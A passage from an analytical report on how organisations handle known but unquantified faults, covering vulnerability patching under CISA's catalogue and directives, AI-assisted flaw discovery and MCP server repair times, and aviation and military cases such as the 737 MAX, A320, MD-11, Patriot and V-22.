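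Neither comparison isolates the effect of the catalogue. Listed flaws always have a remedy, while some of the others may not, and news of an attack would prompt some organisations to act even without a list. The difference also depends on severity. Dark Reading reports that organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times faster if they were listed, but fixed medium ones at almost the same speed whether they were listed or not. Many organisations apparently still rely on the severity score, although a medium flaw that attackers are using may be more urgent than a critical one that nobody has exploited.

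Comparing organisations that must meet the due date with those that need not is more informative, because both see the same list and the same news. SC Media's *Accelerated patching found with CISA KEV catalog listed flaws* reports that organisations outside the federal government met the due date 40% of the time and that federal agencies were 63% more likely to meet it. That would put agencies at about 65%, so they may still miss the date for about a third of flaws. According to CISA, the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among the local governments and infrastructure operators that use its scanning service. Agencies may differ in budget and staff, but the results suggest that a binding date has some effect beyond that of publicity.

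In June 2026 CISA replaced the single test with a more graduated directive, which has agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest (CISA, 2026). FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists four criteria: whether the system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate its use, and how much control the flaw would give the attacker. These are rough substitutes for exposure, frequency and severity, and an agency can judge them without calculating a probability.

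The four answers produce 16 combinations. Tenable, a security company, says the most dangerous flaws need a patch within three days and the least dangerous can wait for the next system upgrade. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited the growing number of flaws found with AI as one reason for the change. Because the directive lets agencies defer lower-risk repairs, their average repair time could rise even if they become safer.

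### The surge of 2026

The CVE List gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. If vendors had been working at full capacity, this increase should have slowed their repairs. Mosk tested this using Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic, an AI company, gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so that they could search their own code and open-source software.

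Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. Disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. To see whether repairs slowed, Mosk used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. These flaws suit this test because outside researchers found them and the Initiative recorded when it told the vendor. Repairs by the firms with access became about 28% faster relative to other vendors outside China. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% faster to 13% slower, so the data don't show a slowdown, but they don't establish an improvement.

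Mosk also examined Linux distributions, which pass fixes from many developers on to users. The distributions still took a median of one day after publication to ship a fix for the Glasswing firms' flaws. The estimates rule out a fall of more than about 11 percentage points in the share fixed within 90 days.

Both tests cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. At the rate of the extra disclosures, about 470 a month, the firms would need 21 months to publish 10,000, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws could be growing. Vendors might also keep up with the Initiative's reports because those have a deadline, but take longer to fix flaws that their own staff find.

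Another apparent gain in speed may depend on which date is used for when the vendor learned of the flaw. Among the firms with access, the median time from reserving a CVE number to publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. But Mosk notes that a vendor that finds its own flaw may reserve the number only when the fix is ready. The interval would then shrink as vendors found more flaws themselves, even if repairs took just as long.

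The extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers. Mosk found that the share of the firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from an initial 1.4%. In a separate comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so these results are reassuring about disclosing more repaired flaws but provide little evidence about publishing unrepaired ones.

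The firms in Project Glasswing are among the best-resourced software makers in the world. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a much younger part of the industry in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. MCP servers are small programs that connect AI agents to tools such as databases, web browsers and file systems, and many are open-source projects. The researchers collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and measured the time from each flaw's first public report to the code change that fixed it.

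Maintainers took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, while the flaws they left unfixed had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. They treated 33 of the flaws as a high priority and fixed another eight with less urgency. They replied to nine reports without fixing the flaw and ignored three.

The average of 37.3 days understates how long the maintainers took, because it leaves out the 12 flaws they had not fixed. Survival analysis can include them. If the 41 fixed flaws took 37.3 days each and the other 12 had been open for 92.3 days each, the flaws had been public for a total of about 2,640 days, or about 64 days per fix. The average wait for a fix would then be about 64 days, assuming the chance of a fix stays the same over time and the maintainers eventually fix everything.

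Shi and colleagues found that four of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. A typical repair changed about 200 lines of code across three files, so a maintainer working alone could easily miss something.

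## Aviation: risk formulas, the 737 MAX, the A320 and the MD-11

Aviation regulators estimate the danger of a known fault more formally than most software companies do. They write the estimate down, so after a crash outsiders can sometimes compare it with what happened. In three recent cases, engineers knew of a fault in an airliner before anyone could measure its risk reliably. The organisations responsible acted within weeks in one case and after more than a decade in another.

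### How the FAA decides

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, makes a quick judgement first and calculates later. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by US scientific advisers, describes how FAA engineers filter reports of accidents, defective parts and maintenance findings, then assess qualitatively whether a problem is urgent. If it is, the agency can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or ground aircraft, and complete the analysis afterwards.

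For less urgent problems, engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. Its general formula is

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability of an unsafe outcome given an occurrence × severity

The first factor combines exposure with the frequency of the fault. Engineers use the formula to calculate several measures, and the FAA's handbook gives guidelines for most of them.

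| Measure | What it estimates | Guideline for passenger aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncorrected fleet risk | Fatal accidents over the fleet's remaining life if nobody fixes the fault | 0.02 |
| Uncorrected individual risk | A person's chance of death per flight hour if nobody fixes it | 1 in 10 million |
| 90-day fleet risk | Deaths in the next 90 days | None; the FAA uses it to set priorities |
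| Fleet risk during the repair programme | Deaths before airlines complete the fix | 3 |
| Individual risk during the repair programme | A person's chance of death per flight hour | Urgent action may be necessary above 1 in 1 million; no passenger flights above 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose that 500 aircraft have 20 years of service left, and that each develops a certain fault once every ten years. The fault would then occur 1,000 times. If one in 10,000 occurrences causes a fatal accident, the FAA should expect 0.1 fatal accidents, five times the guideline, so the fault needs fixing. But in the next 90 days it should expect only about 12 occurrences and 0.001 fatal accidents, so the airlines can probably make the repair during scheduled maintenance.

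The FAA compares the risk with a fixed limit, whereas the break-even rule compares it with the cost of acting. For the FAA, cost mainly affects the timing of a fix, because under the handbook, fixes should be made as soon as reasonably practical.

Engineers can sometimes call a condition unsafe without a reliable estimate of its risk. According to the National Academies, a manual from the FAA's Seattle office includes a qualitative test under which a condition is unsafe, whatever its calculated risk, if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe. This helps with an unquantified flaw because engineers only have to show that the failure could happen. The test doesn't set a deadline for the repair or determine whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime. Only the head of the FAA can ground a fleet, and the agency gives its engineers no numerical threshold for recommending it.

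The National Academies found the formula's structure reasonable but criticised the inputs engineers use. The FAA compares a single best estimate with the guideline and does not require analysts to state how uncertain that estimate is. An estimate of 0.01 accidents is below the guideline of 0.02, but if the plausible range runs from 0.001 to 0.1, the true risk could be five times the guideline. Analysts sometimes choose to vary one input to see how much the result changes. This can miss combined errors, because three inputs that are each three times too low make the result 27 times too low.

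Data are scarcest for the second factor, the chance that a fault leads to disaster. Engineers estimate it mainly by judgement, although they could also use the fault analyses that manufacturers produce when designing an aircraft. TARAM has no method for estimating how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics will respond, which the nuclear industry and NASA have long tried to calculate. The National Academies also learned that the FAA had only one recognised expert on TARAM, so few people inside the agency were well placed to challenge a doubtful figure.

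### The 737 MAX between the two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists three weaknesses in the original design: MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and could move the stabiliser so far that the pilots could not counter it with the control column alone.

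On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the directive ordered airlines to tell pilots about the procedure for recovering from unwanted stabiliser movement, but did not mention MCAS.

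The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for the information. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. On 27 November a Boeing official told representatives of American Airlines' pilots that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

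FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis on 3 December and presented it to the agency's review board eight days later. They estimated that, even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life if Boeing never changed MCAS. That number of crashes is at least 750 times the guideline of 0.02. The FAA had already decided to require a design change, which it expected by July 2019, and it allowed the MAX to fly until then. Boeing delivered almost 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

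On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, and regulators did not finish reviewing the aircraft and its pilot training until late 2020. Boeing had far underestimated how long the repair would take, so even a company that understands the cause of a fault may not know how long it will rely on a temporary safeguard.

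The December estimate depended on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this was far too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test.

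One slow response does not establish a failure rate, and the Lion Air crew had flown without the directive. But the known evidence included a simulated loss and a real one, so the FAA needed a reason to believe that 99 crews in 100 would recover, and it had no way to estimate that proportion.

### How a lifetime total can hide near-term risk

The House committee converted the estimate into one fatal crash every two years. This average is for a fleet of 4,800, but airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft at the time. A simple calculation assumes that all 4,800 would fly for 30 years, or 144,000 aircraft-years in total. Fifteen crashes would then mean one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 350 flies about 86 aircraft-years in 90 days, so its chance of a crash in that time would be roughly 1 in 110.

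That seems fairly low, but the same assumptions imply that MCAS would soon activate by mistake again. If one crew in 100 fails to recover and every failure is fatal, 15 crashes require 1,500 false activations over the fleet's life, or one for every 96 aircraft-years. A fleet of 350 would therefore have about 0.9 in the next 90 days. The FAA was relying on pilots to recover from roughly one false activation every three months. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in 90 days would be 0.45, which gives about a 36% chance of at least one.

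The assumption about pilots also determines whether the risk to an individual passenger looks urgent. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and 1% of crews fail, the risk is about one death in 29 million flight hours. This is below the guideline for an uncorrected fault, even though the lifetime total is hundreds of times above its own guideline. If more than about 29% of crews failed, the risk would exceed one death in a million flight hours, the level at which the handbook says urgent action may be necessary.

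By this rough calculation, even a small simulator trial could have shown the FAA whether the directive was a plausible way to protect passengers until July, without measuring the failure rate precisely. If nine randomly chosen airline crews had all recovered from the fault, the FAA could have ruled out a failure rate of 29% or more with 95% confidence. Supporting the 1% assumption to the same standard would have taken about 300 trials without a failure. The trials would have had to surprise the pilots, who may respond faster when they expect a test than they would on an ordinary flight.

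### The defence of the interim directive

The FAA and Boeing argue that the estimate served its intended purpose. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, said the agency had used the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS, FlightGlobal reports. Boeing said its own calculation agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board had considered the directive and Boeing's guidance to pilots sufficient until the software was ready. On this view, the forecast of 15 crashes assumed the fleet would never be repaired, which nobody intended.

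This answers the crudest criticism, that the FAA expected 15 crashes and accepted them. But it doesn't justify the 1% assumption, which affected the estimated risk over the following months as much as the lifetime total. Boeing's agreement is not very reassuring if its engineers made the same assumption.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that pilots are part of the system and that regulators rely on them in many other emergencies. This principle is reasonable, and every aircraft will probably have some faults that require a pilot's attention. But crews train for an engine failure and know what it looks like. A false MCAS activation could come with several other warnings, then return after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA had also left the system's name out of the directive.

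A Boeing official similarly told the American Airlines pilots that MCAS was not vulnerable to a single failure, because a trained pilot was the backup. If an organisation can count a person as the second defence, it can pass a single-failure test without showing that the person is reliable. The FAA later abandoned this position for the MAX's stabiliser and required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's redesigned software compares two sensors, disregards both if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, and activates only once per event.

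Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. But in written answers to the House committee, he said that after the accident the agency knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had decided on a design change by the time it issued the directive. Investigators still had questions about the sensor's repair and the crew's actions, but the FAA understood the cause well enough to know what Boeing had to change.

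The FAA had a better reason for not grounding the MAX immediately, which was that airlines had no cheap alternative to flying it with MCAS. They could not switch MCAS off, because the aircraft would not then have met the rules on control forces, and there was no earlier approved version to return to. Grounding was far more expensive than issuing the directive, which explains why the FAA was tempted to rely on pilots, but not why it told them so little. Naming MCAS and describing its repeated activations would have taken almost no extra effort and made the directive more useful.

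The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation later examined the FAA's decisions. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the inspector general found that the agency waited for more detailed data after the second crash, and did not overrule staff who wanted a grounding. The inspector general also criticised the lack of measurable data on human performance. HSToday, a security news site, reports that one recommendation was to document how the agency reaches urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations.

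### The A320 rollback

Airbus had a much cheaper remedy when a similar fault appeared in its A320 family. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. Some passengers were injured, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software.

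The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive on 28 November, and Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were affected. Most needed only a rollback to the previous software, which took a few hours each, though some older ones needed new hardware. On 1 December Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

Airbus announced these measures without publishing a probability of another upset. The regulator's directive described the worst case, in which the elevators moved without a command and overstressed the aircraft's structure. Either organisation may have made a private estimate, but neither needed a precise one to justify the rollback.

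Suppose the rollback costs $10,000 per aircraft, or $60 million for the fleet, and a crash would cost $2 billion. The break-even probability of a crash before a permanent fix is then 3%. If grounding a 737 MAX costs $20,000 a day, grounding 350 of them for seven months would cost about $1.5 billion. At the same crash cost, the break-even probability is about 74%. Counting the loss of public trust and the much longer grounding that follows a second crash would lower this figure considerably. But on almost any assumptions, justifying a few hours of maintenance takes far less evidence than justifying months of grounding.

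Airlines had also flown the affected A320s for four weeks after the upset before the weekend of repairs. Until Airbus connected the upset with the software version, it had no reason to think that a rollback would help. Finding the cause made an easy mitigation possible. In the MAX case, Boeing and the FAA identified MCAS quickly but had no earlier software to restore.

### Fourteen years of broken MD-11 bearings

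On 4 November 2025, five days after the A320 upset, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. It climbed about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway, killing 15 people, including the three pilots. The MD-11 is a three-engine aircraft built by McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing.

The engine hangs from a pylon, and metal fittings called lugs attach the pylon to the wing. A spherical bearing in the rear attachment had broken. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found fatigue, the gradual growth of a crack under repeated loads, over about 75% of the bearing's fracture surface (Ryan, *NTSB Issues Update on UPS MD-11 Investigation*). The lugs also had fatigue cracks, according to a report from the board's May 2026 hearing (Skores, 2026, *NTSB probes why a UPS jet lost an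 engine and crashed*).

Boeing had known about broken bearings for at least 14 years. In a 2011 service letter, it told airlines of four similar failures on three other MD-11s. NPR's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (2026) says that Boeing did not consider the failures a threat to flight safety, though it added a visual inspection of the bearing to the maintenance manual. The FAA did not require the inspection.

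UPS never required the detailed inspections that could have found the damage, according to Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*. The airline blames Boeing's assurance that a broken bearing would not endanger the flight. The bearings are also deep inside the mounting and difficult to examine without removing the engine, which a busy airline would need a good reason to do.

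Boeing and FAA officials admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk. They had not realised that a broken bearing could lead to the failure of the lugs that held the engine to the wing. In terms of the FAA's formula, they had treated the probability of disaster after a fracture as practically zero. The formula multiplies that probability by the number of fractures, so further reports of broken bearings would hardly have raised the estimate unless somebody questioned the probability.

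The part's classification may have reinforced the mistake. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by a safety engineer who has worked at Boeing, says the manufacturer had classed the lugs and bearing as secondary structure, meaning their failure should not be catastrophic. Primary parts usually get more frequent inspections. The classification dated from the aircraft's original certification in 1990, and Boeing kept it after the bearings began to fail.

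AVweb's *NTSB*, which covers the hearing, says investigators found nine earlier airline reports covering ten fractures. Boeing had formally reviewed only two of the reports for safety effects, and concluded that neither case endangered the flight. FAA witnesses said airlines sometimes used different names and codes for the same part, which made it hard to find a pattern in the agency's database.

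Even if everyone had seen all ten cases, they would have been little evidence of safety. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten harmless fractures could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a one-in-four chance that the next would be disastrous. Boeing presumably also relied on an engineering analysis of the mounting, but such an analysis should have shown why the lugs would hold after the bearing broke.

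UPS grounded its MD-11s three days after one of them crashed, and the FAA grounded the type the next day. The FAA extended its order to the related DC-10 and MD-10, and inspectors then found displaced bearing parts on three more UPS MD-11s and a DC-10. In May 2026 the FAA allowed MD-11s to return to service once they had been inspected and fitted with new bearings. FedEx resumed flying its MD-11s, while UPS retired its own.

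By July 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause or published its final report. Funk wrote that month that the report might not appear until late 2026 or early 2027. A former investigator told him that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance contractor shared some responsibility. If the final report agrees with the evidence from the hearing, it will describe organisations that knew of the fault but did not understand what it could do.

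### What the cases have in common

| | 737 MAX | A320 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the fault | Engineers soon knew what triggered it, but not how pilots would cope | Airbus connected it with a software version within four weeks | Boeing knew that bearings broke, but misjudged the consequences |
| Main interim options | Cheap advice to pilots, or a costly grounding | A rollback taking hours | Difficult inspections, or a grounding |
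| Trigger for the main response | A second crash | An upset with injuries but no deaths | A crash |
| Time from known evidence to that response | 135 days after the first crash | 29 days to the directive | At least 14 years |

The cost of an effective interim mitigation helps explain why the A320 received a firmer regulatory response than the MAX. Both aircraft had software faults that could push the nose down, and both gave a visible warning. The A320's regulator could order a full mitigation at little cost. For the MAX, the FAA chose a cheap measure whose effectiveness nobody had tested, and turned to the expensive one only after another crash. The number of deaths cannot explain the difference, because the earlier MAX crash had killed 189 people.

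Cost explains less about the MD-11. Removing engines to inspect them would have been expensive, but Boeing and the FAA did not think the danger justified a compulsory inspection. A cheaper inspection might have persuaded UPS to look anyway, though the airline would still have been going against Boeing's assessment. It would have been more useful to ask what happened to the lugs after a bearing failed.

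Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions reliably. The A320 directive came after two MAX crashes had damaged public confidence in Boeing and the FAA, so Airbus and its regulator may have become more cautious. The A320 fault was also easier to deal with because it was linked to one version of the software. If Airbus had needed to design a new program, it might have faced the same choice as Boeing.

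### Hindsight and selection

Democratic staff of the House committee wrote the fullest account of the MAX decisions after both crashes, and they describe the FAA and Boeing as gambling with public safety. If Boeing had finished the software in six weeks and avoided a second crash, few people would have asked who saw the December estimate, but the decision to keep flying would have been just as good or bad. The experiments on near misses found that people rate a manager more highly when the same risky choice happens to succeed. After a disaster, investigators can make the opposite mistake and judge a choice too harshly because of how it ended.

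Records from before the second crash offer some protection against this. The missing reference to MCAS, the slow test pilot and the unsupported 1% assumption would all have been grounds for criticism in December 2018. The crash is weaker evidence, because one-in-110 events sometimes happen, but it should still make people doubt the 1% assumption. Under the rough figures above, a crash within 90 days was about 40 times as likely if half of all crews failed as if one in 100 did. Before settling on the higher rate, people would also need to consider how plausible it was before the crash.

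Selection bias is harder to correct, because investigators mostly study faults that ended badly. Suppose that regulators let airlines manage 1,000 faults with interim measures, and that ten lead to a crash. Investigators find that engineers had given a clear warning about nine of the ten. How well such warnings predict a crash also depends on how many of the other 990 faults engineers warned about, which the crash reports don't show. If they warned about 800 of those, nine of the 809 warnings, or about 1%, preceded a crash. If they warned about only 50, nine of 59 did, or about 15%.

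The A320 case is a partial exception because nobody died, but it too became well known because it was unusual. The directive affected thousands of aircraft at once. Regulators also issue directives that attract little attention outside the industry.

The FAA's handbook does not solve this problem. According to the National Academies, the handbook defends its risk guidelines on the grounds that their results generally agree with the agency's earlier decisions. This shows that the FAA has been consistent, but if the earlier decisions were too slow, decisions that follow the guidelines will be too slow as well.

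A better test would start from the decisions instead of the crashes. Researchers could collect every service letter that manufacturers issued in a given year calling a defect harmless, then follow the affected aircraft for the next 15 years. They could count how often the judgement was wrong and how many inspections airlines avoided because of it, and check whether the wrong judgements had anything in common. The sample would include Boeing's 2011 letter as well as letters about defects that really were harmless.

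## Defence and medicine: the Patriot, the V-22 and the Therac-25

Armies and hospitals have also kept machines in use after learning of a fault, and as with the airliners, the best-documented cases are the ones where people died. In 1991 the US Army had the figures it needed to assess a fault in its Patriot missile system, but nobody did the short calculation required. The US military rated the risks of its V-22 Osprey aircraft, then left many of them unresolved for years. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, relied on a figure that was badly wrong.

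### The Patriot's clock

The US Army designed the Patriot, a mobile air defence system, to shoot down aircraft in Europe. In the Gulf War it had to stop Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles per hour. When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked for it only in the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the missile appeared there, the battery could track it and fire.

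The prediction depended on the computer's clock. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer lost some precision when it converted the count for its calculations. One-tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, just as one-third cannot be written exactly in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tenth of a second came out about a ten-millionth of a second short.

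This error grew in proportion to the running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.0275 seconds after eight (misprinted as 0.0025 in an online transcription of the report). By then the range gate was off by about 55 metres. The designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving, but the batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel generally stayed in one place.

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. By the office's own account, a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The time limit follows directly:

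20% ÷ 8 hours = 2.5% per hour

50% ÷ 2.5% per hour = 20 hours

Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. On 25 February a battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its range gate had shifted by about 250%, five times the limit. The battery did not engage an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

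Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have taken up at most 0.3% of operating time, or 18 minutes for twelve restarts over those 100 hours. Without them, the battery was unable to track a Scud for roughly the last 80 hours. A restart would have given the battery a chance to attempt an interception, though it would not have guaranteed success.

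### A fast repair and a vague warning

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Project Office receives the Israeli data |
| 16 February | It releases corrected software |
| 21 February | It warns users about "very long run times" |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The Army released the permanent fix in five days, much faster than vendors typically patch a security flaw. The software then took ten days to reach Dhahran because, according to Army officials, transport was difficult to arrange in wartime.

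The warning did not have to wait for air transport, but the Project Office took ten days to send it. The message said that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but it did not define "very long". A crew whose battery had been running for three days could not tell whether the warning applied to it. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough. Officials told GAO that they had thought more detail unnecessary because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

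The Project Office knew how fast the error grew but not how long the Patriot batteries were running, which is the exposure term in the formula for expected harm. It could have asked the crews, who knew the running times but not the error's growth rate.

US commanders had also turned down a chance to find the fault themselves. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and they chose not to attach portable ones because they believed a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used recorders and passed their data to the US Army. The American worry was reasonable, since a shutdown during an attack could be fatal. But the commanders had little chance of finding faults they had not foreseen without the recorders. They could have tried a recorder on a single battery first.

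The Army did accept downtime when it saw a reason to. It modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two. The Project Office was adapting the system to a missile the Patriot had never faced, so the clock was one problem among many and is easier to see in hindsight. But the office already had all the information it needed for the calculation.

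### The Osprey's clutch

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy had 429 of them in June 2025, according to Moldafsky's congressional testimony, *Osprey Aircraft* (2026). Four fatal accidents between 2022 and 2024 killed 20 service members. A clutch fault caused one and a gearbox failure caused another.

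In a hard clutch engagement on the V-22, the clutch between an engine and its rotor slips and then suddenly grips again, which sends a shock through the machinery. Crews first experienced the problem in 2010, and the military classed it as a serious risk, according to a December 2025 review by NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, quoted by the aviation news site The Air Current. The V-22 programme redesigned the clutch, ran tests and updated its procedures and simulators, but had no effective protection against the worst outcome until 2023. In June 2022 the fault caused a crash in California that killed five Marines.

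As protection, the services eventually set an age limit on the input quill assembly, a part that joins the gearbox to the engine. From 3 February 2023 they restricted flights by aircraft with older assemblies until mechanics had replaced those parts. The programme office kept the limit secret, but Defense One (2023) reports that it was 800 flight hours. One assembly on the aircraft that crashed in California had flown 2,437 hours, more than three times that limit.

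The NAVAIR review attributes the delay partly to an incomplete understanding of how the assembly failed, but an age limit did not require a full explanation. Aviation Week's *Gearbox Issue’s Root Cause Elusive As USAF Investigates V-22 Crashes* reports that the Air Force was considering new assemblies for all its Ospreys while the root cause was still unknown, and that the Marine Corps and Navy were deciding whether to do the same. NAVAIR's *V-22 Joint Program Issues Bulletin to Restrict Flights* (2023) justified the limit by citing a growing number of events and ongoing engineering analysis.

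The engineers may have wanted to know the cause before acting, as the device managers did in the recall experiment. They may also have needed time to see that older parts were more dangerous. According to Janes, there had been only 15 confirmed events by February 2023. The first three or four might not have shown any pattern.

### Flawed gears

The V-22's gearbox fault begins in the steel, where impurities called inclusions leave weak points in a gear and cracks can start. In the decade before a fatal crash off Japan in November 2023, ten components failed in flight because of this defect, according to documents reviewed in *Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024). The manufacturer and the programme office had analysed the problem, but nobody told pilots, who might have responded differently to signs of a failing gearbox had they known.

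In a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*, the Air Force's accident investigators also criticised the programme for introducing some precautions against gearbox risks without stressing how severe the danger was, and for not changing the training on how to react to gearbox warnings. Better training would have cost far less than a new gearbox.

The crash killed eight people, and the military grounded the fleet for about three months. When flights resumed in March 2024, Ospreys had to stay within 30 minutes of a landing site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft*. This seriously handicaps the Navy, which uses the aircraft to carry people and cargo to ships at sea. During the grounding, the commander of a Marine unit in the Pacific said the unit could still do its missions, but with more difficulty (Loewenson, 2024, *How the Osprey grounding affected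 a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific*). The Navy still deploys Ospreys under the restrictions, and a US carrier left with three on board in March 2026 (McDonald, 2026, *CMV-22B Ospreys deploy with Bush despite flight restrictions*).

In November 2024 another flawed V-22 gear broke, though the crew landed safely. *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the gear had met every material specification when it was made. Checking parts against the specification therefore could not have caught the flaw. Investigators found that most such failures happened early in a gear's life, so in December NAVAIR placed extra restrictions on aircraft with newer gearboxes.

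Unlike the clutch fault, which mostly affected older parts, the gear fault was most dangerous early in a gear's life. If the services had replaced gears more often with new ones of the same steel, they would have kept more aircraft in that early period. Engineers needed to know which aircraft were most at risk, even if they did not know the root cause.

The permanent fix is a gearbox made of purer steel. A risk assessment from December 2024, seen by The Air Current, estimated that the new steel would prevent 85% of these gear failures but still leave the expected rate of catastrophes above one per million flight hours. In June 2024 officials said that unrestricted flight would not return before mid-2025, according to The Aviationist's *V-22 Osprey Flights to be Restricted Until 2026, Won’t Get Tanker Capability* (2025). Defense Daily's *V-22s to Resume Restriction-Free Flight a Year Later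 Than Initially Projected* reports that the expected date has since moved to December 2027.

Estimates of when every gearbox will be replaced vary even more widely. Officials told Congress they planned to finish by 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*, while the NAVAIR review gives 2034. Defense Daily puts production at a dozen gearboxes a month. Each aircraft needs two, so supplying the 429 US aircraft at that rate would take about six years, even with no spares. The later date looks more realistic unless production increases. In February 2026 a gearbox failure forced another Osprey to make an emergency landing, according to Defense One's *Another Osprey makes emergency landing as military rushes to fix elusive mechanical* (2026).

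### Why the Osprey's risks stayed open

GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 28 unresolved risks involving the aircraft's parts and systems, with a median age of about nine years. Seventeen had been open for six to 14 years. These figures exclude closed risks, so they do not measure the usual response time. If engineers resolve the easy problems quickly, the remaining ones will be mainly old and difficult. The programme had closed 45 of the 79 risk assessments it had identified since 2010. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) claims that the programme has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006.

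The accident record is stronger evidence of delay. The Osprey had 12 accidents of the most serious class in four years, and seven involved failures of parts that the programme had already identified as a major problem, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Five of those had catastrophic outcomes.

A lack of risk estimates does not explain this record well. The military classed 12 of the unresolved risks as potentially catastrophic and likely to occur at least once per million flight hours. But it rated each risk separately, and NAVAIR did not regularly reassess the combined danger after the aircraft entered service. Ten risks that each cause one catastrophe per million hours would together cause one every 100,000 hours.

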